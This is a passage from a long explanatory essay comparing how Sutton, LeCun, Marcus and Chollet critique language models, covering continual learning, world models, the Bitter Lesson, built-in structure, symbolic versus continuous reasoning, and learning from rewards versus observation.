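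Since then he has sounded more accommodating. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. They still wouldn't build on an existing model. Their method learns how fast each weight should change while it learns everything else, so Javed thinks a new model would have to use it from the start.

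### Does learning in context count?

Patel's other reply was that language models already learn within their context, for example by picking up the rules of a new game. He suggested that a model might also learn to train itself by calling a fine-tuning program as a tool.

Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had tried something close to Patel's idea in June 2025. They had a model write study notes on a passage, then trained it on those notes. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones, which is the same forgetting that Sutton wants to cure.

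Sutton doesn't think changes in context are enough. Creating a language model forms a vast number of new concepts in its weights, and he wants that process to continue. Javed explained that the model has already learned how to respond to different contexts, so new text only selects among those responses. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet.

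A model that masters an unfamiliar game in one session seems to have learned something, but it loses what it learned unless the harness saves it. Saved notes may be enough for facts, such as which client dislikes phone calls. They are less likely to be enough for a skill that takes years of practice, since a person can't learn to walk from notes. It is still unknown how much ordinary work depends on such facts and how much on such skills. Companies could study this by comparing, over several months, agents that keep notes with agents that update their weights.

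### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in an October 2025 essay called "Animals vs Ghosts". He pointed out that a baby zebra can run soon after birth, which it can't have learned from rewards in its own lifetime. Most of that ability came from evolution. Karpathy saw pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, and language models as ghosts made from what people have written, rather than as animals. He thought they might become more like animals over time, or might be useful in a different way, as planes are different from birds.

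Sutton wants to build almost nothing into an agent. He said in Shanghai that even three-dimensional space is just a detail of our particular world, and that an agent should discover it from actions, observations and rewards. A newborn zebra that can run between obstacles apparently doesn't have to. This is a problem for Sutton's view of what to build in, but not for continual learning, because the zebra keeps learning all its life. Sutton could reply that machines have an easier way to inherit knowledge, since developers can copy a trained agent and let the copy keep learning. He told Sequoia that he takes inspiration from animals but doesn't require AI to resemble them. In that case, though, his observation that squirrels don't go to school is weak evidence against training a machine on text.

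### Sutton's forecasts

Sutton told Patel that he expected systems that learn from experience to appear, and that they could perform much better than language models and supersede them. There is little sign of this so far. He hasn't given a date, so the forecast can't yet be proved wrong.

*“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Sutton gave a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. In talks around 2015, he had given 25% for 2030 and 50% for 2040. The advances of the past decade have therefore not raised his estimates, which is consistent with his view that language models are a breakthrough in language and not in the science of mind. When he joined Keen, he told The Logic that the company meant to develop fundamental algorithms for AI by 2030.

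At the same event in Shanghai, someone asked when learning from experience would have its "ChatGPT moment". Sutton said that in a sense it had already come, because the public had become aware of the idea. He thought another milestone would be a general-purpose robot that could learn a basic movement from a single try.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is easier to check. It wants to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with current technology, since keeping that many weights in memory would probably take more power than that. Sutton expects computers to become 100 times more efficient in five to ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today, which Oak Lab has yet to build, would then need only 20. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, as he assumes, a 100-fold gain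 would take the full ten years, and five years would bring only about a tenfold gain.

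## Where do the four agree, and do they mean the same thing?

The phrase "dead end" makes the four critics sound more united than they are. LeCun uses it himself. In Sutton's case it comes from the title that Patel gave their interview, while Sutton's own complaint was that a system without a goal is "starting in the wrong place". People who call language models a dead end may mean any of three things:

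- Scaling isn't enough. Bigger models, more text and more computing power won't produce human-level AI by themselves.
- Something must be added. A human-level system could contain a language model, but engineers would also have to give it a component or a way of learning that language models lack.
- The foundation is wrong. Researchers should start from a different kind of system, and a language model will be a minor part of the result at most.

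All four accept that scaling isn't enough, which is also the safest of the claims. The claim that language models are the wrong foundation is much riskier, because a human-level system built around a language model would refute it, even if that system also needed many other parts.

"Something must be added" is the hardest claim to test, because people can disagree about what counts as an addition. If a network develops the missing ability through reinforcement learning, a critic can call the new training stage an addition while a supporter calls it more training.

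### How far each critic goes

Marcus thinks something must be added to language models, and he wants neural networks and classical AI to work together. In September 2025, he criticized "pure" language models in *Game over for pure LLMs*. Later that autumn, he wrote in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* that language models are "not the royal road" to AGI. In December he called them useful and a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). None of this rules out a language model as one part of an eventual AGI system, and he admires Claude Code, which runs on one.

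Chollet's position is less clear. His remark that pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" implies only that scaling isn't enough. Summify's summary of his 2026 interview describes the focus on scaling language models as possibly "suboptimal" and program synthesis as more efficient. A suboptimal method could still reach human-level AI, so this objection is more about efficiency than about whether scaling can work. His own design also keeps a large role for deep learning, which would extract reusable abstractions from massive datasets, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. That description leaves open whether the network could be a language model.

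LeCun goes furthest. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from language models, according to a Korea Herald report relayed by 凤凰网. He accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, which he attributes to the predictable sequences in such work. His Davos forecast covered only the central part of an AI system, so he may still allow language models a smaller role.

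Sutton's view was close to LeCun's in 2025, when he rejected Patel's suggestion that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. His position has since softened. When Sonya Huang asked in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* whether Oak Lab's methods could be applied to language models, Javed said "absolutely", as long as the models were new, and Sutton didn't object. So Oak Lab's complaint is now mainly about how companies train language models and then freeze them. Sutton still thinks today's models "might be at risk" if his architecture works.

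### What they mean by "world model"

Marcus named the need for world models as one of the main points on which he and Sutton agreed. LeCun has made world models the centre of his research. Chollet talks more about abstraction, but the programs he wants machines to find would serve much the same purpose. So all four seem to think language models lack the same thing, but they describe it differently.

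LeCun wants a world model that learns to predict abstract states, and his JEPA models are early versions of this network. After LeCun left Meta, Marcus concluded that LeCun had "the right name for a thing we need" but hadn't built it. Marcus thinks a world model must contain explicit, structured knowledge about things like time, space, causes, people and objects, and that software must be able to look it up directly (Marcus, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*). He called LeCun's version another opaque neural network.

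Sutton is strict about the word "model" in a different way. According to 胡, he said in Shanghai that he would never call a neural network a "model" just because it is a network. He keeps the word for a transition model, which predicts what actions lead to. One example he gave Patel was Patel's understanding of how he had travelled from California to Edmonton for the interview.

Part of the confusion is that a world model can both keep track of how things are now and predict how they will change. Marcus puts more weight on keeping track, since he thinks language models hallucinate because they lack a reliable record. LeCun and Sutton put more weight on prediction because they want machines that plan.

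### Ten moves in an unfamiliar game

An example makes the differences easier to see. A player faces a six-by-six grid of coloured squares, with four unlabelled buttons, no instructions and no score. It presses button 1, and a blue square moves one step to the right. A second press moves it again, but a third does nothing because a grey square is in the way. Two presses of button 2 move the blue square down. Two more presses of button 1 move it onto a yellow square, which disappears at the same moment as a red square near the bottom of the grid. Button 3 moves the blue square left. The player presses it twice and button 2 once, making ten moves in total.

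The blue square is now just above the gap where the red square was, and there is a green square on the other side. The player hasn't tried button 4 and doesn't know that reaching the green square ends the level.

None of the four has described this particular game, but their designs suggest what each would want the player to do.

LeCun's system would use an encoder to turn each screen into a list of numbers. After ten moves, it would have the list for the current screen, some recent lists in short-term memory, and a predictor that estimates what each button will do. It would need to have learned most of this from other games or videos, because ten moves are far too few to train an encoder.

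To choose its next move, the system would run several sequences of button presses through the predictor and pick the one with the lowest cost. But a cost requires a goal. Assran and colleagues gave their robots a picture of the goal, but nobody gives this system one. The designers would have to build in something like curiosity, for example by assigning a low cost to actions whose results the predictor is unsure of. The system might then press button 4.

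The system would fail if its predictions left out something that mattered. An encoder should ignore details like blades of grass, but one that had learned to ignore small coloured details might also leave out the yellow square. The system could then predict the blue square's movements perfectly and still never learn how to remove the red one.

**Marcus.** The player would keep a record that a person could read:

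- blue square: column 3, row 4
- red square: gone since move 7
- button 2: moves the blue square down
- for any x, if x is grey, x blocks the blue square

The last entry uses a variable, so it covers every grey square on the grid, including those the player hasn't touched. A reasoning program would combine the record with general knowledge (for example, that removing a barrier often opens a path) and would probably choose button 2 again.

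Winning the level wouldn't be enough for Marcus. If the player pressed the right buttons but then said the red square was still there, it would have the fault he blames for hallucination. He would also object if nobody could find out what the player had recorded.

**Chollet.** The player would look for a short program that takes a screen and a button press and outputs the next screen. The program has to reproduce all ten results, but many programs can do that. One removes the red square when the blue square touches the yellow one. Another removes it on move 7 whatever the player does. A program that lists the ten screens also fits, but it is long and can't predict the eleventh.

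Preferring short programs rules out the list but doesn't clearly decide between the other two. If the player can restart the level, it could avoid the yellow square for seven moves and see whether the red one still disappears. It could also use either program to look for a route to the green square, since both predict the same outcomes from here. A good player would weigh the value of finding out more against the number of extra moves needed.

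In his 2025 talk, Chollet asked for tests of whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and pick up skills as efficiently as people do. A system that needs 5,000 moves where people need 50 would therefore fail, even if it finished every level of the game.

Each of the ten moves would slightly change the weights of Sutton's agent. Its transition model would get better at predicting what the buttons do, and its value function would change if anything affected its expected reward.

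This game shows no score, so the agent would need a reward of its own. Sutton told 金 that a baby tries one problem after another and moves on when it gets bored, meaning it has stopped learning from what it is doing. He thinks an agent could measure its own learning progress and treat that as a reward. With that reward, the agent would soon stop pushing against the grey square and might try button 4.

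Sutton would consider it a failure if the agent finished the game with the same weights it started with. But learning by changing weights can be slow. With a fixed step size of 0.1, one event moves a simple prediction a tenth of the way towards what happened, and it takes 22 events to get 90% of the way. The yellow square has disappeared only once. Sutton wants agents that adapt after a few short episodes. Larger step sizes for reliable patterns would help, but the agent would have to know early on which patterns were reliable, as people presumably do from other games.

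The four kinds of world model can overlap. Chollet's program predicts the result of an action, so it could serve as Sutton's transition model if the agent learned it from its own moves. It could also satisfy Marcus, because people can read it. LeCun's predictor does a similar job, but people can't read it.

Even so, the four could disagree about whether the same player had a world model. GPT-6 Astra kept written notes on game rules, which come close to the record Marcus describes, but by Sutton's standard the model learned nothing because its weights stayed the same. A claim that language models have or lack a world model is therefore hard to assess until somebody specifies what the model must store and predict.

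### Novelty, data and planning

The four also agree that machines should handle unfamiliar situations, and they mostly mean the same thing by this. Marcus has written for nearly 30 years about distribution shift, his name for what happens when a network is given cases unlike its training data. Chollet builds tests around unfamiliar tasks, and LeCun defines intelligence by the ability to handle them. All three would count failure on a simple, unfamiliar game as evidence for their views and success as at least some evidence against them.

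Sutton thinks of novelty a little differently. He told Patel that a person lives in only one world, and that chess and Atari games are different states of it rather than different tasks. He cares whether learning in one state helps in another. He also expects an agent to meet surprises throughout its life, so a poor first attempt matters less to him than a failure to improve.

The four agree much less about data than they seem to. Chollet and Marcus want machines to learn more from less data. LeCun wants a machine to need little practice at a new task, but he accepts training it on a million hours of video first.

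Sutton's main complaint is almost the opposite of Chollet's. He thinks language models will run out of data, because people have written a limited amount, and he wants systems that can get far more data by acting. In July 2026 he told a conference that the industry had already used up many of its best sources (金). An agent that learns for years from its own actions may be what Sutton wants and still be very inefficient by Chollet's measure.

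LeCun and Sutton agree most about planning. Sutton thinks the field lacks the ability to plan with a learned model, which is very close to what LeCun has been trying to build since 2022. They also agree that plans must work at several levels of detail, and both illustrate this with a journey between cities. They can therefore use the same kind of evidence, a machine that learns how its surroundings work and then makes long plans in them.

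Marcus and Chollet want planning too, but they put more emphasis on the reasoning that comes before it. In the grid game, that reasoning would help the player decide what the yellow square does, and planning would then get it to the green square.

Marcus also said that he and Sutton agree about "the limitations of pure prediction". They do agree about the limitations of predicting text, but Sutton regards prediction as one of the basic ways animals learn, and LeCun's whole programme is based on it. Sutton and LeCun both accept that prediction can teach a machine a great deal, and they object to what language models predict.

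### Allies and credit

Marcus has been the keenest to treat the others as allies. He had always thought Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" overstated its case, and he was due to criticise it at the Royal Society in London about a week after Patel's interview with Sutton came out. After reading a summary of the interview, he wrote that one could replace Sutton's name with his own "without changing a word", and declared the game over for pure language models.

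Sutton replied by publicly saluting Marcus for his criticism of language models. Marcus called the reply "astonishingly gracious" and later described Sutton's agreement as "seismic". He listed it alongside Apple's puzzle paper and the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as signs that hopes of imminent AGI were collapsing.

The salute shows that a leading researcher shared Marcus's doubts, but it isn't new evidence that they are right. Sutton also had his own reasons, and a lack of symbols was not one of them. He told Patel that general methods such as learning and search had "totally won" against methods built on human knowledge, in which he included symbolic methods. Marcus admitted that they agreed less about solutions. He would rely more on symbols and innate constraints and less on reinforcement learning, but he thought AI would quite likely need some of both.

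Marcus is much less friendly towards LeCun. He says that he began criticizing language models in 2019 and that LeCun had come round to a very similar critique by the end of 2022. In November 2025 he published an essay accusing LeCun of ignoring or belittling the work of nearly a dozen people, including Marcus himself and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. He later added three more names, including Judea Pearl, known for his work on causality.

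Marcus has a good case that he made the argument first. His 2020 paper used GPT-2's mistakes to argue for explicit models of the world, two years before LeCun's position paper. But this doesn't show that LeCun took the argument from him. LeCun had spent years trying to predict video, and his main reasons for doubting language models come from that work. He also rejects the symbols that Marcus considers essential. LeCun said at a computer vision conference in September 2026 that JEPA grew out of earlier work, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, but that concerns the origins of his design, not who criticised language models first.

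When LeCun left Meta, Marcus still took his side. He thought Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg had hired to lead Meta's AI work, had made it impossible for LeCun to stay. He was glad LeCun's new company would try something different and saluted him for it. But he doubted it would succeed, partly because he expected LeCun's habit of not crediting others to hurt morale, and partly because JEPA had produced only a handful of papers, which didn't seem "earth-shaking".

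He also reprinted a LinkedIn post whose author argued that JEPA contains no geometry, no physics and no causal map. That claim now looks too strong, because later tests by Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWorldModel learned something about how objects move. Marcus's complaint that nobody can read such a model's knowledge directly still applies.

Sutton has been more generous to LeCun. He told 金 in July 2026 that LeCun's company was one of several new firms devoted to learning from experience. By Sutton's own definition this is doubtful, because V-JEPA 2 learned from recordings rather than from its own actions, and even its robot data came from arms it wasn't controlling.

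## How much should designers build in, and must reasoning use symbols?

Every AI system starts with something its designers chose, even if it is only a rule for adjusting weights. The four critics disagree about how much more a machine should start with and about whether reasoning needs symbols. These are separate questions, because a machine could learn its symbols and designers can build in plenty of structure that isn't symbolic. They are easy to confuse because Marcus argues for both symbols and built-in structure.

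### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in four fields:

- In chess, most researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves.
- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge. Some 20 years after the chess result, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
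- In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced them.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. During a three-year project, the available computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Suppose a hand-built trick helps as much as ten times the computing power would, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. Rivals without the trick will catch up in less than seven years. By then, the trick may have made the program too complicated to use the extra power well.

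Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods of discovery, especially search and learning. He would leave out even simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because the world is endlessly complex and a machine should discover them for itself.

Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, complicates this history a little because it also judged positions with thousands of hand-designed features. Later events support Sutton, though. By 2024, a neural network had replaced the last hand-written rules for judging positions in Stockfish, the leading chess program, which still used search. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a major computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. It also cites a study in which general methods for stabilising training did much better than techniques designed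 specially for reinforcement learning.

Sutton says designers shouldn't build in symmetries of space, but his vision example includes an exception, which he mentions himself. Modern networks kept convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so a network that learns to detect an ear in one corner can detect it anywhere.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

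Language models seem to fit the essay well because they use enormous computing power and a general learning method, but Sutton told Patel that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. If systems that learn from experience overtake them, as he expects, he will consider that another instance of the bitter lesson.

This goes beyond what Sutton wrote in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Speech recognisers learned from recordings of people, and vision networks learned from photographs that people had labelled, yet he counted both as successes for learning. He objected to knowledge that researchers design into a program. A language model gets its knowledge from text by a general method, so by the essay's standard it looks more like a success.

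Sutton's best evidence against relying on human data is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned from games against itself and beat earlier versions that had learned from human games. But Go, unlike most jobs, has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can produce as many useful games as its computers allow. Sutton himself told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and didn't have to apply to the next 70.

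### What AlphaZero was given

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that its designers had given it a great deal:

- the rules of Go and the structure of the board
- Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling possible continuations and keeping statistics on how they turn out
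- convolutional layers, which suit patterns that can appear anywhere on the board
- a procedure that exploits the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections

Its successor AlphaZero also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The designers left the rotation procedure out of the chess version because rotating a chessboard changes the game. Marcus points out that people made this choice using their knowledge of chess.

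He summed up his view in a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus argues that a can never be zero because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best when performance is averaged over all possible problems. A method that does well on some problems must therefore contain assumptions that suit them. Chollet and LeCun cite the same theorem. It proves that something has to be built in but doesn't establish how much, and Sutton's two methods would meet that requirement.

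AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on tree search. DeepMind rated the complete program at 5,185 and its neural network, choosing moves without looking ahead, at 3,055. With a gap that large, the network alone would almost never beat the complete program. AlphaGo Zero was therefore not a "blank slate", but this doesn't refute Sutton, since search is one of the two methods he recommends.

The rules of Go are a better example of domain knowledge, but MuZero, which also played Atari games, matched AlphaZero without being given them. Marcus had expected a system for both board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than DeepMind's earlier systems for either. He was about half right, because MuZero had the tree search that the Atari system lacked but started with less knowledge of the board games than AlphaZero.

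### The debate at New York University

On 5 October 2017, LeCun and Marcus debated how much machines need to start with. The organisers' announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* (NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness), said LeCun thought general learning mechanisms would play the most important role. Marcus thought AI systems would be limited unless they had much more innate machinery for particular domains. He listed ten candidates, including objects, causality and operations over variables. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed him about the list, LeCun said that none of the ten needed to be innate.

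Marcus later quoted LeCun's own early work against him. LeCun had written in 1989 that a network generalises better when more knowledge is built into it, and his convolutional network famously demonstrated this.

LeCun explained his view more fully four months after the debate, in a discussion with the Stanford linguist Christopher Manning. According to See (2018), who moderated it, Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data. LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because any built-in assumption will be wrong for some of the data. He said a similar network without such constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. He also suggested that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

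In 2020, a team at Google tested something close to this by applying the transformer, the network design behind most language models, to images. It has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network, although it still cuts each picture into square patches and processes them all with the same weights. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when the team trained it on 1.3 million images, but better when they pretrained it on 300 million. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 also uses a transformer.

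Built-in structure can make up for a lack of data, as Manning said, but it may stop helping when data are plentiful, as LeCun and Sutton would expect. So a team with 62 hours of robot recordings has much more reason to build in structure than a company with most of the text on the internet.

### What LeCun and Chollet would build in

LeCun would design quite a lot by hand, including the modules of his planning loop and the machine's basic drives. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, also describe a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules to the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds fixed limits on behaviour to this list. The machine would learn everything else, including what objects are and how they move.

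Chollet takes a middle position. In 2019, he argued that people learn quickly because of what they are born with, and he listed four kinds of core knowledge:

- objects hold together, keep existing and affect each other only by contact
- some things are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides

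He thought general AI systems should have these principles hard-coded, which puts him closer to Marcus than to Sutton. But he also wanted any test of intelligence to list all the knowledge it assumes.

Chollet also gives an example of a drawback of built-in knowledge. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, probably because their brains evolved for navigation. When experimenters ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

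The evidence from babies doesn't settle what machines need. LeCun told Manyika that most six-month-olds haven't worked out that every unsupported object falls, while ten-month-olds have, which suggests that they learn it by watching. But some innate abilities appear late, and a two-month-old has already been awake for hundreds of hours, so even early abilities may be learned. Marcus cites better evidence, a study in which newborns, who'd had hardly any time to learn, picked up abstract patterns much like those in his own experiment with older babies.

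Even if a baby inherits some knowledge, a machine might be able to learn it. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) treats it as an open empirical question whether language models have, or could acquire, abilities like core knowledge. Marcus also accepts that experiments must decide what AI needs. He complains that the field prefers to start with as little built-in knowledge as possible and has never searched systematically for the kind that would help most.

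### Does the lesson rule out variables?

Sutton's essay excludes facts about the world and allows methods for discovering them. Sorting Marcus's ten candidates by that standard gives a mixed result:

| Candidate | Is it a claim about the world? |
|---|---|
| Structured, algebraic representations | No |
| Operations over variables | No |
| A distinction between kinds and individuals | No |
| Weighing costs and benefits | No, and Sutton's agents do something similar with a value function |
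| Causality | Partly, though Sutton also builds in a model of what actions lead to |
| Objects | Yes |
| Sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and lasting individuals | Mostly, though sets are general |
| What an object can be used for | Yes |
| Continuity in space and time | Yes |
| Recognising a thing wherever it appears | Yes, though the vision networks Sutton praises have it |

A variable contains no knowledge about the world, since x can stand for a number, a person or a chess piece. Sutton's argument, as he wrote it, therefore doesn't rule out building in variables, but it does count against much of the rest of Marcus's list.

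Sutton might answer that symbolic systems have already lost to the general methods of search and learning. But the systems that lost usually combined symbols with knowledge supplied by human experts, so their defeat doesn't show which of the two was at fault. Marcus counts tree search as a symbolic technique, so he and Sutton can both claim some of the same programs as evidence. Deep Blue, for example, had no neural network and searched by applying exact rules to discrete positions.

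Researchers could test a proposed component by training systems with and without it at several sizes. If its advantage disappears as data and computing power grow, as happened with convolution, the bitter lesson applies. If the advantage lasts or grows, the component is the sort of general method Sutton recommends. The transformer is a human-designed example. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that it made better use of long texts than older recurrent networks did, so it outperformed them as models grew. Marcus needs a similar result for built-in variables in a large, general-purpose model.

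### Can reasoning be continuous?

LeCun's main objection to symbols is about learning. In an interview with Lex Fridman, he said that discrete logic is incompatible with gradient-based learning, in which training follows a slope towards better weights. Take the rule "output 1 if x is above 0, and 0 otherwise". At x = −1 the output is 0, and a slightly larger x still gives 0. There is no slope, so training can't tell which way to move. A smooth version of the rule has one:

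output = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

With k = 1, the output at x = −1 is 0.27 and rises with x, so training has a slope to follow. With k = 20, the function is much closer to the exact rule, but the output at x = −1 is about two billionths and the slope is almost zero. Making the rule more exact therefore makes it harder to learn in this way.

LeCun favours an idea that Geoffrey Hinton has promoted for decades, which is to replace symbols with vectors (lists of numbers) and logic with continuous functions. Reasoning then means adjusting numbers until a quantity called energy is as low as possible. Suppose a system knows that either Ann or Bob has the key, but not both, and that Ann doesn't have it. Let a and b say how true it is that each of them has the key, from 0 for false to 1 for true:

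energy = (a + b − 1)² + a²

The first term is zero when a and b add up to 1, and the second is zero when Ann doesn't have the key. If the system starts at a = b = 0.5 and keeps moving downhill, it approaches a = 0 and b = 1, which means Bob has the key. The system has made a deduction without applying a rule of logic. In LeCun's design, trained networks would supply much of the energy function, so nobody would have to write one for each puzzle.

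The example also shows a difficulty with continuous reasoning. Without the clue about Ann, the energy is (a + b − 1)², which is already zero at a = b = 0.5. Those values may fairly express uncertainty, but they aren't a possible answer to who has the key. A designer can add a penalty for in-between values, such as a²(1 − a)² and the same for b. This creates several separate valleys in the energy, and in a bigger problem the system can get stuck in the wrong one. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion combinations of 0s and 1s. Continuous reasoning can use slopes as a guide, but it still faces the exponential growth in possibilities that makes symbolic search hard. LeCun acknowledged to Manyika that search problems are intractable most of the time.

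Some researchers are trying to build models that don't reason in words. In *JEPA-Reasoner*, Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2025) separate reasoning, which happens in internal representations, from producing tokens. They argue that reasoning in current language models is vulnerable because the models do both in a single sequence.

### The case for exact rules

Marcus told Hoffmann that approximating a function is not the same as learning it. A list of even numbers, however long, doesn't contain the idea of an even number. Chollet makes a related point in his textbook, Deep Learning with Python, describing deep learning models as big curves fitted to data.

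Addition shows why a smooth curve can be a poor fit. Adding 1 to 999,998 changes one digit, while adding 1 to 999,999 changes all six and adds a seventh. Someone who knows how to carry digits can do both sums, and can also add numbers with a thousand digits. Exact procedures are also easy to combine. A programmer can use addition inside a multiplication program without worrying that the sums will be slightly wrong.

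Marcus and Chollet still want neural networks for vague categories such as chairs, which nobody has defined by rules. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call hybrids of neural and symbolic systems the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

### The exchange in *Noema*

LeCun ended his 2022 position paper by asking whether reasoning needs symbols. In the blog post *My main response to LeCun's position paper* (2022), one reader answered that it does and compared symbols to an index, which lets a reasoner go straight to any part of what it knows.

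That June, LeCun and Jacob Browning, a philosopher in his department, wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They asked whether designers have to build this ability in, and argued that symbols are mostly cultural inventions. In their account, people's ancestors could recognise prey and predict its movements before they had words, maps and rituals, which they developed over the last two million years to coordinate with each other. Silent reasoning in words grew out of those public practices. A machine might likewise learn to use symbols after it has learned about the world.

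Browning and LeCun also warned that a built-in symbol module would be a bottleneck, because all reasoning would have to pass through something people had designed. This could rule out solutions that people wouldn't think of. They noted that researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s without finding a complete solution, though they didn't want anyone to stop trying.

In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus welcomed the essay as a "monumental concession". In 2015, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had called for replacing the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors. Marcus also denied ever saying that symbols must be innate. In 2001 he had called it unlikely, but not impossible, that a system could learn them, and he insisted only that such learning requires something innate. In his view, a system that learns symbols is still a hybrid. He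 asked why LeCun would hard-wire a machine's drives and six modules but refuse to include a little symbol manipulation.

Marcus is right to separate how a system acquired its symbols from whether it uses them. Part of the answer to his question about LeCun's modules is that LeCun wants them all to be differentiable so that gradients can pass through. Marcus replied that symbols don't rule out differentiation, but he didn't show how to combine the two well. The bottleneck argument has become weaker since 2022, because language-model agents can call a code interpreter when they need exact results and ignore it otherwise. A symbolic component therefore doesn't have to be involved in every step of reasoning.

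### How to tell learned symbols from built-in ones

Researchers can tell whether a machine's symbols were built in or learned by examining it before training. It is harder to tell whether learned symbols are as good as built-in ones. Marcus distinguishes systems that come with full symbol manipulation, such as programming languages, from those that can acquire it with suitable training and those that never can. In 2022, he put deep learning in the last group, with some caveats. One of his examples was Minerva, a Google language model that still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers.

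A good test is to train a system on short sums and then give it longer ones. Built-in addition works from the first attempt, at any length that fits in memory. A network that learns the procedure should fail early in training and later become accurate on sums longer than any it has seen. One that only fits its examples should become less accurate once the numbers are slightly longer than those in training.

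Two experiments from 2024 suggest that Marcus's verdict was too pessimistic. In one, researchers taught GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards, to multiply by writing out its steps, then gradually removed the steps. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy, while standard training failed beyond four digits. The experiment doesn't show that the model could handle longer numbers.

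The other experiment directly tested whether a transformer could add longer numbers than those it had trained on. Researchers gave it a label for each digit's position within its number and trained it to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It then added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, which is still less reliable than a pocket calculator. The network learned how to add, but people had supplied the labels that let it line up the digits. The result supports both Marcus's claim that a little built-in structure can make learning far more efficient and LeCun's claim that a network can learn the procedure itself.

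## Should a machine learn by watching the world or by pursuing rewards?

LeCun and Sutton both want a machine that can predict the consequences of its actions, but they disagree about where most of its learning should come from. LeCun thinks it should learn mainly by predicting what it observes, including much that it didn't cause. Sutton thinks it should learn from the consequences of its own actions, with reward defining which consequences are good.

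### LeCun's cake

At the 2016 NeurIPS conference, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the sponge, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, such as the names of objects in photographs. In unsupervised learning, the machine predicts some parts of its input from other parts, so nobody has to label the data. By 2019 he was calling this self-supervised learning, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). Language models are pretrained this way.

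The proportions of the cake come from a rough estimate of how much information each training example gives the machine. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides, put it like this:

- reinforcement learning: a few bits, and only for some examples
- supervised learning: 10 to 10,000 bits
- unsupervised learning: millions of bits

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. LeCun told Lex Fridman that a label chosen from 1,000 equally likely categories gives log₂(1,000) bits, or just under 10. A verdict of "good" or "bad" gives at most one. The slides also include a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about 10^14 connections and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so experience would have to supply about 100,000 pieces of information per second to set every connection. Hinton thought only the senses could supply that much.

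*bits per sample*, an essay on Patel's website, does similar arithmetic for language models. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and the model gives the right token a probability of p:

information from seeing the right answer = −log₂ p

average information from a pass or fail = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

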